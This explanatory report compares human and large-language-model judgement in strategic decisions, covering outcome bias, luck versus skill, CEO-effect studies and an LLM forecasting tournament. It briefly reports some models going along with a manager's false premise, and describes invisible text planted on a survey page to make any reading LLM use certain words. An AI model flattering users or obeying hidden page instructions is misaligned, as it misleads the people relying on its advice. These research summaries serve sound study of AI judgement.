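# Human and Machine Judgement in Strategic Decisions: Who Decides Better, and How to Measure It

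## What is a strategic decision, and what does it mean to decide well?

A strategic decision is a choice that commits large resources, is hard to reverse, and has uncertain results that take a long time to appear. Firms make such decisions when they enter a foreign market, buy a competitor or spend years of research money on an untested technology, and governments do when they respond to a military threat. Some of the advice leaders get on these choices now comes from large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out other tasks in words. An executive or officer can describe a problem to an LLM in ordinary prose and get back a recommendation with reasons. Researchers in management, psychology and military studies have begun to test whether these recommendations are better than the judgement of experienced people, and the answer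 depends largely on what "better" means.

### What makes a decision strategic

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, gather five features from several decades of management research. Strategic decisions are complex, with parts that depend on one another. The stakes are high. The decision-maker takes on commitments that run over several periods and that nobody can fully undo. Feedback comes late and mixed with noise, and the situation lacks clear precedents or rules. Rivals who respond add a further difficulty. A bank that grants a consumer loan works under nearly the opposite conditions:

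| | Granting a consumer loan | Entering a foreign market |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A tiny share of the bank's capital | Sometimes the future of the firm |
| Reversal | The bank can absorb or sell a bad loan | The firm recovers only part of what it spent on sites, staff and contracts |
| Feedback | Repayment or default, usually clear-cut | Profits years later, mixed up with exchange rates and the business cycle |
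| Precedents | Thousands of similar applicants with known results | A few loosely similar cases |
| Rivals | Barely notice one loan | Cut prices or copy the move |

The row on precedents explains why machines were used in lending long before they were used in strategy. Earlier AI systems learned from many past cases, all in the same format and labelled with the right answer. As Allen and McDonald point out, such data rarely if ever exist for strategic decisions. An LLM can give an answer from an unstructured description of a new case, so it has only recently become possible to compare machines with human strategists. But the lack of precedents also makes the answers hard to check. A bank can compare a loan officer with a formula over a thousand applicants to find out which lends better, but nobody can test two chief executives that way.

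Other definitions emphasize a decision's connections to other decisions more than its size. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, focus on how a decision depends on the firm's other current decisions, the decisions of other economic actors, and decisions at other points in time. Van den Steen (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others. An airline's choice to compete on low fares would qualify because it settles much about aircraft, routes and staffing, while a large but routine fuel purchase would not.

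The label "strategic" is a poor guide to whether a decision is strategic. *Special Issue Introduction* (2018) summarises a classification by Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony that includes "hyped" decisions, one-off choices that people wrongly call strategic, and "hidden" ones, which are strategic although nobody calls them so. A study described as a test of strategic decision-making may therefore have tested something else, so its task is worth checking against the features above.

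In *What Makes Strategic Decisions Different* (2013), Phil Rosenzweig, a professor at the business school IMD, distinguishes decisions by how much the decision-maker can influence the outcome and whether success means doing well or doing better than others. A shopper choosing jam cannot improve the jam and does not need to choose better than other shoppers. A team that estimates how long its own project will take can work faster to meet the estimate. An investor in a contest for the highest return cannot influence how the shares perform but must beat the other contestants. In strategic decisions such as market entries, product launches and acquisitions, the decision-maker can influence the outcome and must also beat rivals.

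That combination makes the quality of a decision hard to measure. If leaders shape the result after choosing, the same choice can succeed under one leader and fail under another, so the result depends on more than the choice. Rosenzweig adds that laboratory research has mostly studied decisions like buying jam, because experimenters can compare people's answers more easily when nobody can influence what follows. He also argues that strategists need a degree of confidence that looks excessive by ordinary standards. This argument is weaker, and the measurement problem does not depend on it. He supports it with examples from business, sport and politics but no data, and concedes that optimism does not reliably bring success.

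### The parts of a decision, and the parts a machine supplies

Suppose a furniture maker's sales have stopped growing. Someone frames the problem by concluding that the home market is full, though dated designs might equally be the cause. Managers then find options, such as opening shops in Poland, buying a Polish chain or licensing the brand. They forecast what each would bring and weigh values, such as growth against the owners' wish to keep control. They choose, which means committing the money, and then carry out the choice, which includes hiring people and negotiating deals.

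The early steps limit the later ones. *Strategizing before strategic decision making* (Nickerson and Argyres, 2018) argues that how people formulate a problem affects the alternatives they develop, the decision they take and how they implement it. If the furniture maker's real problem is its designs, even the best possible forecast of the Polish market will not help.

Suppose a manager asks an LLM whether to open shops in Poland or buy a chain there. The answer covers the middle of the list. It forecasts results, perhaps adds an option, and names a preferred course. The manager's question supplies the frame and some of the values, and the model assumes any values the manager left out. Commitment and execution stay with the firm. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introductory essay to a journal issue, describes a similar division across four levels of reasoning, from extending a trend to inventing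 a business model that does not yet exist. At every level the machine predicts, estimates or recombines, while people define the problem and authorise the commitment. The essay presents this as the position "at least for now" and does not rule out a wider role for machines later.

The way a decision is framed affects the advice a model gives. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) gave four LLMs 30 managerial scenarios and had people clear up the ambiguities in them. This improved the advice for strategic, tactical and operational decisions, most of all in how well it respected the stated constraints. They also gave the models flawed instructions from a fictional manager. Some models challenged the false premise and others went along with it. A score for an AI's advice therefore partly reflects how well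 the question was written, so a fair comparison has to give the human expert and the machine the same brief.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could know at the time, whatever happened afterwards. A small gamble makes the distinction concrete. A man can take $200 for certain, or give it up for an 80% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of nothing. If he gambles and wins he is $100 better off than with the sure payment. If he loses he is $200 worse off. On average the gamble gains him

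0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $200 = $40.

This average is the bet's expected value, and it is positive. The man still goes home with nothing one time in five, even though he makes the same decision, at the same odds, as when he wins.

Expected value is only the simplest standard. Someone who needs the $200 for rent may be right to take it, since the quality of a choice depends on how likely the results are and what they are worth to the person. A firm that would go bankrupt if one acquisition failed is in a similar position. Unlike the result of the spin, though, the man's need for the rent money was something he knew about when he chose.

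Jonathan Baron and John Hershey put this gamble to forty people. Their paper *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) reports five experiments on outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by how well the person made it. Participants rated the thinking behind the man's choice from −30 to 30, knowing that a fair roulette wheel settled the result and that he had no information they lacked. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. Ratings also depended on what the gamble would have paid when he declined it. When he took the safe $200, the average was 15.1 if participants learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

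In the first of the five experiments, twenty students read about a physician who decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students' average rating of the decision was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The experimenters later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias themselves.

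In the last experiment, Baron and Hershey found that people tended to become more willing to delegate to someone who had won, even when the winner had made the weaker decision. They asked 111 students whether they would let a fellow student bet on their behalf, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. The fellow student drew first from a deck of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. A red first card is a reason to stay with the unknown deck, so switching was a weaker decision after a win than after a loss. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student decide and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

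These samples were small, but much larger ones have shown the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after death, a gap of more than one standard deviation. The survey behind *Twin-2K-500* (2025), with more than 2,000 people, gave the operation a 2% risk of death in the version where it failed and an 8% risk in the version where it succeeded. The decision that failed was therefore the better one, but its ratings still averaged only 0.88, compared with 1.66 for the one that succeeded.

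Nearly all the students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count in judging a decision, but most participants in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues thought they should. For many people, then, outcome bias may be more an opinion than a mistake. Baron and Hershey themselves name two situations in which that opinion is reasonable. When a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. And over a series of similar decisions, results show the true odds. Directors who review a failed acquisition are usually in the first situation. They know only part of what the chief executive knew, so the failure is some evidence about the decision, though probably weaker than they think.

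None of these participants was a director judging a real acquisition, and Aiyer and colleagues cite work suggesting that senior people show less of the bias. But the bias may be stronger in the boardroom, because nobody there knows the odds, as the people who rated the $200 gamble and the bypass operation with its 8% death rate did. Once people know an outcome, they tend to remember it as having seemed more likely than it did, which biases their verdict further in the same direction. Comparisons of people with machines should therefore collect verdicts on both sides' decisions before the outcome is known, or give the judges only what was known at the time.

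### Four yardsticks

Studies of human and machine judgement measure "better" in four ways, each of which catches something the rest miss.

Leaders are paid for real results, such as profit from a new market or a threat that receded. These results reflect every part of a decision, including the framing and the execution, so a single result doesn't show which part was responsible. Luck also affects results, so it takes many decisions to tell a good strategist from a lucky one. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the leader had picked another option.

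A second method is to measure forecast accuracy. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had managers, investors and LLMs predict which of 30 technology ventures would raise the most on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while the campaigns were still running. All the ventures launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read the results beforehand. Forecasts like these are made before the outcome is known and then scored against it, so hindsight cannot bias them. But this method tests only one of the six parts of a decision. The forecasters did not look for options of their own, commit a company's money or run any of the ventures, so in Rosenzweig's terms they had no control.

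Simulations capture some of what forecasting leaves out. Allen and McDonald had LLMs play Back Bay Battery, a business-school exercise in which the player divides a research budget between an established technology and an emerging one over eight periods. Early moves constrain later ones and feedback is slow, but unlike in a real market, researchers can run the same decision hundreds of times and see what other choices would have led to. Csaszar and colleagues object that a simulation, unlike a real market, has a known payoff structure. Its designer has decided in advance which strategies succeed. Somebody must also decide what counts as winning. Allen and McDonald combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology into one score, and a different mix could change how the players rank.

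Expert ratings are the quickest and most flexible of the four. Experts can assess advice on any problem, including how well it frames the question, without waiting years for a result that would bias them. Ozturk Birim and colleagues, for example, used an automated evaluator, checked against human judgement, to score advice on agreement, practicality, justification and respect for constraints. But experts can agree and still be wrong. In earlier research that Csaszar and colleagues discuss, an LLM's assessments of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 with those of venture capitalists, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They point out that this doesn't show whether either is correct, since both may share the same biases.

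The choice of measure matters outside research too. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, and that deep reasoning will matter less for its adoption. If so, firms will hand forecasting to AI first because forecasts are easy to score, even if their leaders' mistakes were not in forecasting.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued publicly over how much authority to hand to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more capable than people. She cited past remarks in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured turning "life-critical"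 decisions over to such systems, and his view that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its story. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

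Strategic decisions are hard to place on either side of Amodei's line. Recommending whether to buy a competitor looks like a task, but a firm that always follows the recommendation has also let the machine weigh the firm's values and commit its money. The case for handing decisions to machines also rests on evidence that hardly exists for strategic decisions. Mills writes that proponents point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Those statistics build up over a great many similar trips, whereas a chief executive may buy five companies in a career.

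## How many decisions does it take to tell skill from luck?

Suppose a firm wants to know whether its chief executive or an AI system is better at choosing acquisitions, so it counts how often each one's choices succeed. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 50%, the difference could be worth a lot of money, but five acquisitions would almost never reveal it, and fifty usually would not either. A short formula gives the number of decisions needed for a reliable comparison, and for strategic decisions it is often more than anyone makes in a career.

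### Comparing two success rates

The standard formula for the number of decisions needed from each side, *n*, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%: if the two sides were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. The part in square brackets measures how much luck moves the two records about. For success rates of 60% and 50%,

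n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385.

At five decisions a year, 385 decisions take 77 years. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Success rates | Decisions needed from each side | Years at five a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% against 50% | about 1,560 | 312 |
| 60% against 50% | 385 | 77 |
| 70% against 50% | 91 | 18 |
| 80% against 50% | 36 | 7 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, because the formula divides by the gap squared. Very large differences show up within a few years, but two competent strategists probably don't differ by 30 percentage points, and five strategic decisions a year is a lot for one person.

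A firm that stops early can easily choose the worse strategist. After 25 decisions each, or five years, the weaker strategist, with a 50% success rate, has the better record about one time in five. The test would detect the difference only about 11% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" from such a small study is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

The formula also assumes that luck affects each decision independently. Five acquisitions made just before the same recession are all exposed to it, so they provide less evidence of skill than five unrelated ones. Giving the executive and the AI model the same cases reduces the number of decisions needed, but over 77 years the firm would replace both many times.

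### What a run of successes is worth

Boards rarely use significance tests to choose leaders and are more likely to hire someone who has been right several times in a row. If 1,000 leaders made decisions that succeeded or failed on the flip of a coin, about 31 would have a perfect record after five decisions, because the chance of five successes in a row is 1 in 32. One would probably still have a perfect record after ten.

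Whether a perfect record means anything depends on how common real skill is. Suppose that 5% of advisers are good, meaning right 70% of the time, and the other 95% are right half the time. Out of 1,000 advisers, 50 are good, and about 8.4 of those will get five out of five (50 × 0.7⁵). Of the 950 others, about 29.7 will do the same (950 × 0.5⁵). The chance that an adviser with a perfect record is good is therefore

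8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 29.7) ≈ 22%.

This is Bayesian updating, which starts with how likely something was beforehand and adjusts that by how well each explanation fits the new evidence. Five straight successes raise the chance that the adviser is good from 5% to 22%, so the adviser is still probably no better than a coin flip. A failure on the sixth decision lowers the chance to about 15%. It takes nine straight successes to pass 50%, and even a good adviser manages nine in a row only 4% of the time. An adviser who succeeds at the expected rate of 70% needs about 72 decisions to bring the estimate to 95%.

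The result depends on the assumption that 5% of advisers are good. If half were good, getting five out of five right would raise the chance that an adviser is good to 84%. A board that already has strong reasons to trust an adviser can learn something from a short record, but most of its confidence comes from those reasons.

Some leaders care less about average success than about avoiding disaster, such as a bankruptcy or an unintended war. A record without disasters is also weak evidence of skill. By the rule of three, if nothing has gone badly wrong in *n* decisions, the disaster rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 30 decisions without a disaster, that limit is about 10%. Someone whose decisions lead to disaster one time in ten would still avoid it in all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 decisions without a disaster,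 or 60 years at five a year.

### When one decision dominates the total

So far every success has counted the same, but in business one may be worth more than all the others together. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people* that the top 0.5% of start-ups funded by the investment firm Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the group's total market value. An investor who picked 50 Y Combinator start-ups at random would have about a 78% chance of owning none of the top 0.5%.

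Skewed payoffs like these make skill much harder to see. For example, two research directors each spend $1 million per project. The better one finds a $100 million product in 2% of projects and the other in 1%, and all other projects earn nothing. After 50 projects each, the better director is ahead only 47% of the time. They are tied 35% of the time, and the weaker one is ahead 18% of the time. By the formula above, it takes about 2,300 projects from each director to tell them apart.

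Outcomes can also be skewed by rare, large losses. Suppose each of a strategist's decisions has a 90% chance of earning $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $100 million. The strategist loses an average of $1 million per decision but still has a 35% chance of ten straight successes. Counting successes makes this strategist look excellent, and the verdict from total profit depends on whether a large loss has happened yet.

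### How much of a firm's performance is due to its chief executive?

Management researchers have tried to make up for short individual records by studying thousands of chief executives at once. They take each firm's yearly return on assets (its profit divided by the value of what it owns) and estimate how much of the variation is associated with the year, the industry, the firm and, last, the chief executive. The chief executive's share is called the "CEO effect", and most estimates are near 15%.

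Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that most of the measured effect of chief executives on firm performance was luck. In data on large American firms, he first found that chief executives appeared to account for 17.7% of the variation in performance. He then replaced every firm's returns with random numbers, left the rest of the data unchanged, and ran the analysis again. Chief executives can't influence random numbers, so the effect should have been zero, but it averaged 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation in performance could clearly be attributed to chief executives rather than chance.

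*Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) repeated both steps with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms. It too found an effect in random numbers, of 11.0%, again because the records are short. The method fits a separate average to each chief executive, which means 2,228 more averages than there are firms. In purely random data, each extra average accounts for about 1/20,348 of the variation in 20,348 yearly results, so all 2,228 account for about 11%.

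A standard correction called adjusted R-squared removes this artefact. With it, the effect in random numbers fell to zero, and the effect in the real data fell from 18.0% to 13.0%. Quigley and Graffin then used multilevel modelling, a technique designed for data in which years are grouped by executive and executives by firm. It put the effect at 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random numbers. Their argument is stronger than Fitza's on this point, because Fitza subtracted what luck would add if it alone determined a firm's results, whereas year, industry and firm account for more than a third of the variation in the real data.

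But luck can also last. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. Such a problem can hurt results for much of a chief executive's tenure, and no statistical correction for short records will separate it from bad leadership. They reply that lasting luck should hide real differences between executives about as often as it creates false ones, so it would cancel out over many executives. This reply is weak because the CEO effect measures how widely results vary between executives, and luck that is unrelated to skill increases that variation even if good and bad luck cancel in the average. If skill has a standard deviation of 3 points between executives and lasting luck has one of 4, their results have a standard deviation of 5 points (3² + 4² = 5²), and luck accounts for nearly two-thirds of the measured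 variance.

*How much do CEOs really matter* (Fitza, 2017) answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of chief executives is "almost indistinguishable" from luck whatever the method. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) had compared executives with their circumstances in more detail and found a far larger effect than the usual methods give. *The "CEO in context" technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) generally confirmed a high effect in a much bigger sample, though using the same technique again could also reproduce its errors. *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* (Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt, 2023) used a model that allows a firm's good or bad year to carry over into the next. It concluded that the very large effects are spurious, but that "nearly indistinguishable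 from chance" is also unwarranted.

A harder test is whether knowing who runs a firm helps a model predict results it was not trained on. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Adding information about the chief executive improved the predictions very little, and close to 100 alternative models gave consistent results. A seminar paper, *Contextualized CEO Effect*, reports that this information is more useful in a different form. Its neural networks explained 3.54 percentage points more of the variation in unseen results when they were given text about executives' biographies and their firms' situations. Some of that gain may come from the text about the firms.

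Chief executives probably matter, but researchers disagree about how much, even with thousands of executives to study. There is better evidence that chief executives differ than about which ones are good. The CEO effect also includes how well they hire, negotiate and carry out their plans, so it doesn't isolate the quality of their decisions.

### Why the top performer may not be the most skilled

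When luck has a large effect on results, the most successful leader may not be the best guess for the most skilled. In a model that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012, average skill is highest a little below the very top of the ranking. The model covers settings where success brings more success, as when a product becomes more useful because other people already use it. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that the strength of this feedback varies more between people in the model than their skill does. Strong feedback can turn a little early luck into enormous success even for someone of ordinary ability, while a very able person with weak feedback does well but not spectacularly. The very top therefore fills up with people who had strong feedback.

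Liu and Denrell also tested whether people recognise this. Even with clear feedback and a reward for accuracy, 58% of observers mistook the most successful performers for the most skilled, according to a University of Warwick press release.

Pop music data give the model some support. *Huge success in business is largely based on luck* (Liu, 2020) looked at 8,297 acts in the American charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average, and acts that had reached places 22 to 30 had the best prospects. Similarly, firms growing by more than 34% a year had lower expected growth the next year than those growing by 32% to 34%. That second band is only two percentage points wide, so the result may depend on the cutoffs Liu chose.

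He also followed up the 50 firms that three business bestsellers, including *In Search of Excellence* and *Good to Great*, had presented as models. Sixteen failed within five years of publication, and 23 fell behind the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Only five of the other 11 kept up a similar level of excellence. Most of the firms therefore didn't sustain the success that readers were trying to copy, though we can't tell whether they did worse than average without the failure rate of ordinary firms over the same years.

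The evidence on individuals is more disputed. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared Swedish men's wages with their scores on military entrance tests. Ability rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor ($57,300) a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them (Fortune, 2023). A reply, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, finds instead that the relationship gets steeper near the top. Neither paper measures strategic judgement, which may have little to do with these test scores.

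A strategist can also finish first by taking large risks. Liu and Tsay describe a model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable results, regardless of its average. A contest to find the best of many strategists, human or machine, can therefore reward recklessness.

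### Rating generals

Military commanders seem easier to rate than executives, since battles usually have a winner and some generals fought dozens. According to We Are The Mighty, Ethan Arsht took data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia. He compared the result of each battle with what a replacement general would have achieved with the same forces, then added up each general's differences. Napoleon ranked far ahead of everyone else. InsideHook's *The Greatest Tactical General in History by the Numbers* notes, among the ranking's limits, that it leaves out terrain and rates tactics in single battles, not the strategy of a whole war. Arsht called it a fun side project, not serious scholarship.

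The size of the data set is also misleading. If each battle had one commander on each side, 3,580 battles would give 6,619 generals an average of about 1.1 battles each. The ranking favours generals who fought often, because it adds up scores over a career.

A personal project, *CDB90 Historical Battle Database*, deals with short records more carefully. It covers 660 engagements from 1600 to 1973 and treats every general as if he had already fought about five battles and won 65% of them. The Duke of Wellington won all six of his battles in the data, which gives him an estimated success rate of

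(6 + 3.25) ÷ (6 + 5) ≈ 84%.

Napoleon's estimate barely moves, because he has 25 battles. Wellington's still has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points and depends on the starting assumption. If that were 50% instead of 65%, the same six victories would give 77%. The method also can't correct for generals who had better armies or chose weaker opponents. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, tried more seriously to account for such advantages. They used battles from the same period to estimate how force strength and non-material factors contribute to victory, much as an economist estimates how labour and machinery contribute to a factory's output. Their analysis explains the outcomes of battles but does not rank commanders.

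### The experts who are left

Comparisons between people and machines usually use senior executives, investors with good records, high-ranking officers or other successful people as the human baseline. These people got there partly because their earlier decisions turned out well, and those whose decisions turned out badly are no longer available to recruit. This survivorship affects the baseline in two ways.

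People who reach the top have all passed the same filters, so they differ little in skill and luck accounts for more of the differences in their results. March tested this idea in 1977 on the careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin. According to Liu and Tsay, the chances of promotion or dismissal hardly varied from one superintendent to another, roughly as in a lottery among equally able people.

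Selecting people by their results can also favour the lucky over the skilled. In *When More Selection is Worse* (2017), Denrell, Liu and Le Mens simulated 50 firms, each with high (1) or low (0) skill. A firm's performance was its skill plus luck, and in every period new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck changed from period to period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily. But when each firm kept its initial luck and extreme luck was fairly common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

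This happens because only firms with extreme results survived that long. To reach a performance of 20, an unskilled firm needs luck of 20 and a skilled one needs luck of 19, and the two are almost equally likely under this simulation's distribution. A new firm with a performance of 20 therefore has only a 53% chance of being skilled, compared with 71% for a new firm with a performance of 2. Real careers probably lie between the two versions. An executive who joins a growing industry at the right moment can benefit for decades, but most people also have fresh luck with each new decision.

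Suppose researchers compare an AI system with experts chosen from the 1,000 advisers in the earlier example, and recruit only those who have been right five times out of five. About 38 qualify, and roughly 30 of them are no better than chance. On the next decision, these panelists will be right about 54% of the time on average. An AI system that is right 58% of the time would beat that average, but would still be much worse than the eight or so panelists who are right 70% of the time. The same kind of selection can make the AI system look better than it is, if its developers tried many versions and entered the one that happened to score best.

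## Do machines predict strategic outcomes better than experts?

Short records are less of a problem in forecasting, because a forecaster can put probabilities on a hundred mergers, elections and ceasefires in a few months and soon find out how each one ended. Researchers have therefore compared people and machines on prediction for much longer than on any other part of strategic judgement. In the earliest comparisons, the machine was a formula worked out by hand.

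### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how people will behave: a trained clinician's impression of a case, and a formula applied to the facts of the case. He found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. In all but one, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. William Grove and colleagues later collected 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were clearly better in nearly half the studies, roughly level in nearly half, and clearly worse in eight. Experienced judges did no better against the formulas than novices did.

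One reason is consistency. A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, and a person often does not. Suppose a formula's scores correlate at 0.50 with what happens. A judge weighs the facts exactly as the formula does, but her mood and the order of the files add random variation as large as the spread of the formula's own scores. Her judgements then correlate with the outcome at

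0.50 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.35.

She understands the problem as well as the formula does and still loses almost a third of her accuracy to noise.

The other reason is that formulas use sensible weights, and Robyn Dawes showed that even equal weights can work well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a university department choosing graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with professors' ratings of the same students a few years later. Dawes put test scores, college grades and the quality of the student's college on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated at 0.48 with the professors' ratings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because it covers only students the committee had admitted, which narrows the range of its ratings. But equal weights did well on Dawes's other data sets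 too. When the measures are all positively correlated with each other, most reasonable weightings produce similar rankings.

Someone still had to know which variables to add up. Knowing which ones to use is easy for graduate admissions, but it may be most of the problem for a market entry.

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in past data. But experts see such exceptions too often. If a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 70% of the time, an expert who reverses some of them improves accuracy only if more than half of the ones she reverses are wrong. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Science*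 in 1989 and found that people who could overrule a formula generally did worse than the formula alone.

Strategic decisions probably involve more unusual facts that justify overruling a formula than parole hearings do. For example, a chief executive may know that a rival's founder is ill and wants to sell. Unlike Meehl's formulas, an LLM can use that fact, but only if someone writes it down.

### Political experts and superforecasters

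The psychologist Philip Tetlock extended the comparison to politics. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what it meant to be an expert. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay much the same.

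Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that the experts he studied barely beat giving every answer the same probability. They did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists in a region were hardly more accurate than well-informed outsiders. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds.

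These results count against experts, but an average score can hide a weakness in a rule that extends the present trend. The rule will never predict a coup or a collapse in demand. It scores well because most years bring neither, but those are the events a general staff or a board most wants to be warned about.

Some people do forecast well. From 2011 the US intelligence community ran a large forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers. Each year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, which is far more than luck would produce. Superforecasters are therefore a better human baseline than executives with five successes behind them, at least for the kind of question superforecasters practise on.

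### Thirty live ventures

The Kickstarter tournament by Csaszar and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether LLMs predict business outcomes better than people. The researchers summarised each of the 30 American technology projects anonymously in about 500 words, leaving out the product's name and the sum raised so far. All the forecasters made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the results came in.

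Nineteen LLMs each compared all 30 projects in pairs, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. For each pair, the model wrote a short analysis and named the project it expected to raise more money. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The researchers also recruited 346 managers through the survey site Prolific, who made three comparisons each, and pooled their choices into one ranking. They had excluded other participants who failed attention checks or seemed to be using AI, which they detected partly with invisible text that told any LLM reading the page to use certain words. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects from printed sheets, on camera and without technology.

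The main measure was the rank correlation between predicted and actual order. It runs from −1 to 1, and for *n* projects without ties it is

1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)],

where *d* is the number of places between a project's predicted and actual rank. Working backwards from this formula gives the typical size of each forecaster's errors (the square root of the average d²):

| | Rank correlation | Typical error | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money captured |
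|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' pooled ranking | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% | 85% |
| Random order | 0 | 12 places | 50% | 19% |

The paper's introduction gives the best investor about 60% of pairs, but the results section has 67%, which fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

The gap between the best model and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time. That just misses the usual 5% threshold but passes the 10% threshold that Csaszar and colleagues use. The comparison also takes the best of 19 models but the best of only three investors, so luck is more likely to have raised the top model's score. But most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky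 model. The worst of the three investors scored 0.04, no better than a random ordering.

The evidence against the managers looks stronger, with a gap of 0.55 and a p-value of 0.001. However, the 346 managers made three comparisons each, which gives only 1,038 judgements for 870 comparisons, so a typical comparison was judged by one manager. Crowds usually judge well because many people answer the same question and their errors cancel. Here, errors could cancel only partly, when each project's wins were added up.

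### The ring and the vacuum cleaner

The last column of the table seems to contradict the others. The managers ranked the projects hardly better than chance, yet their top five raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much.

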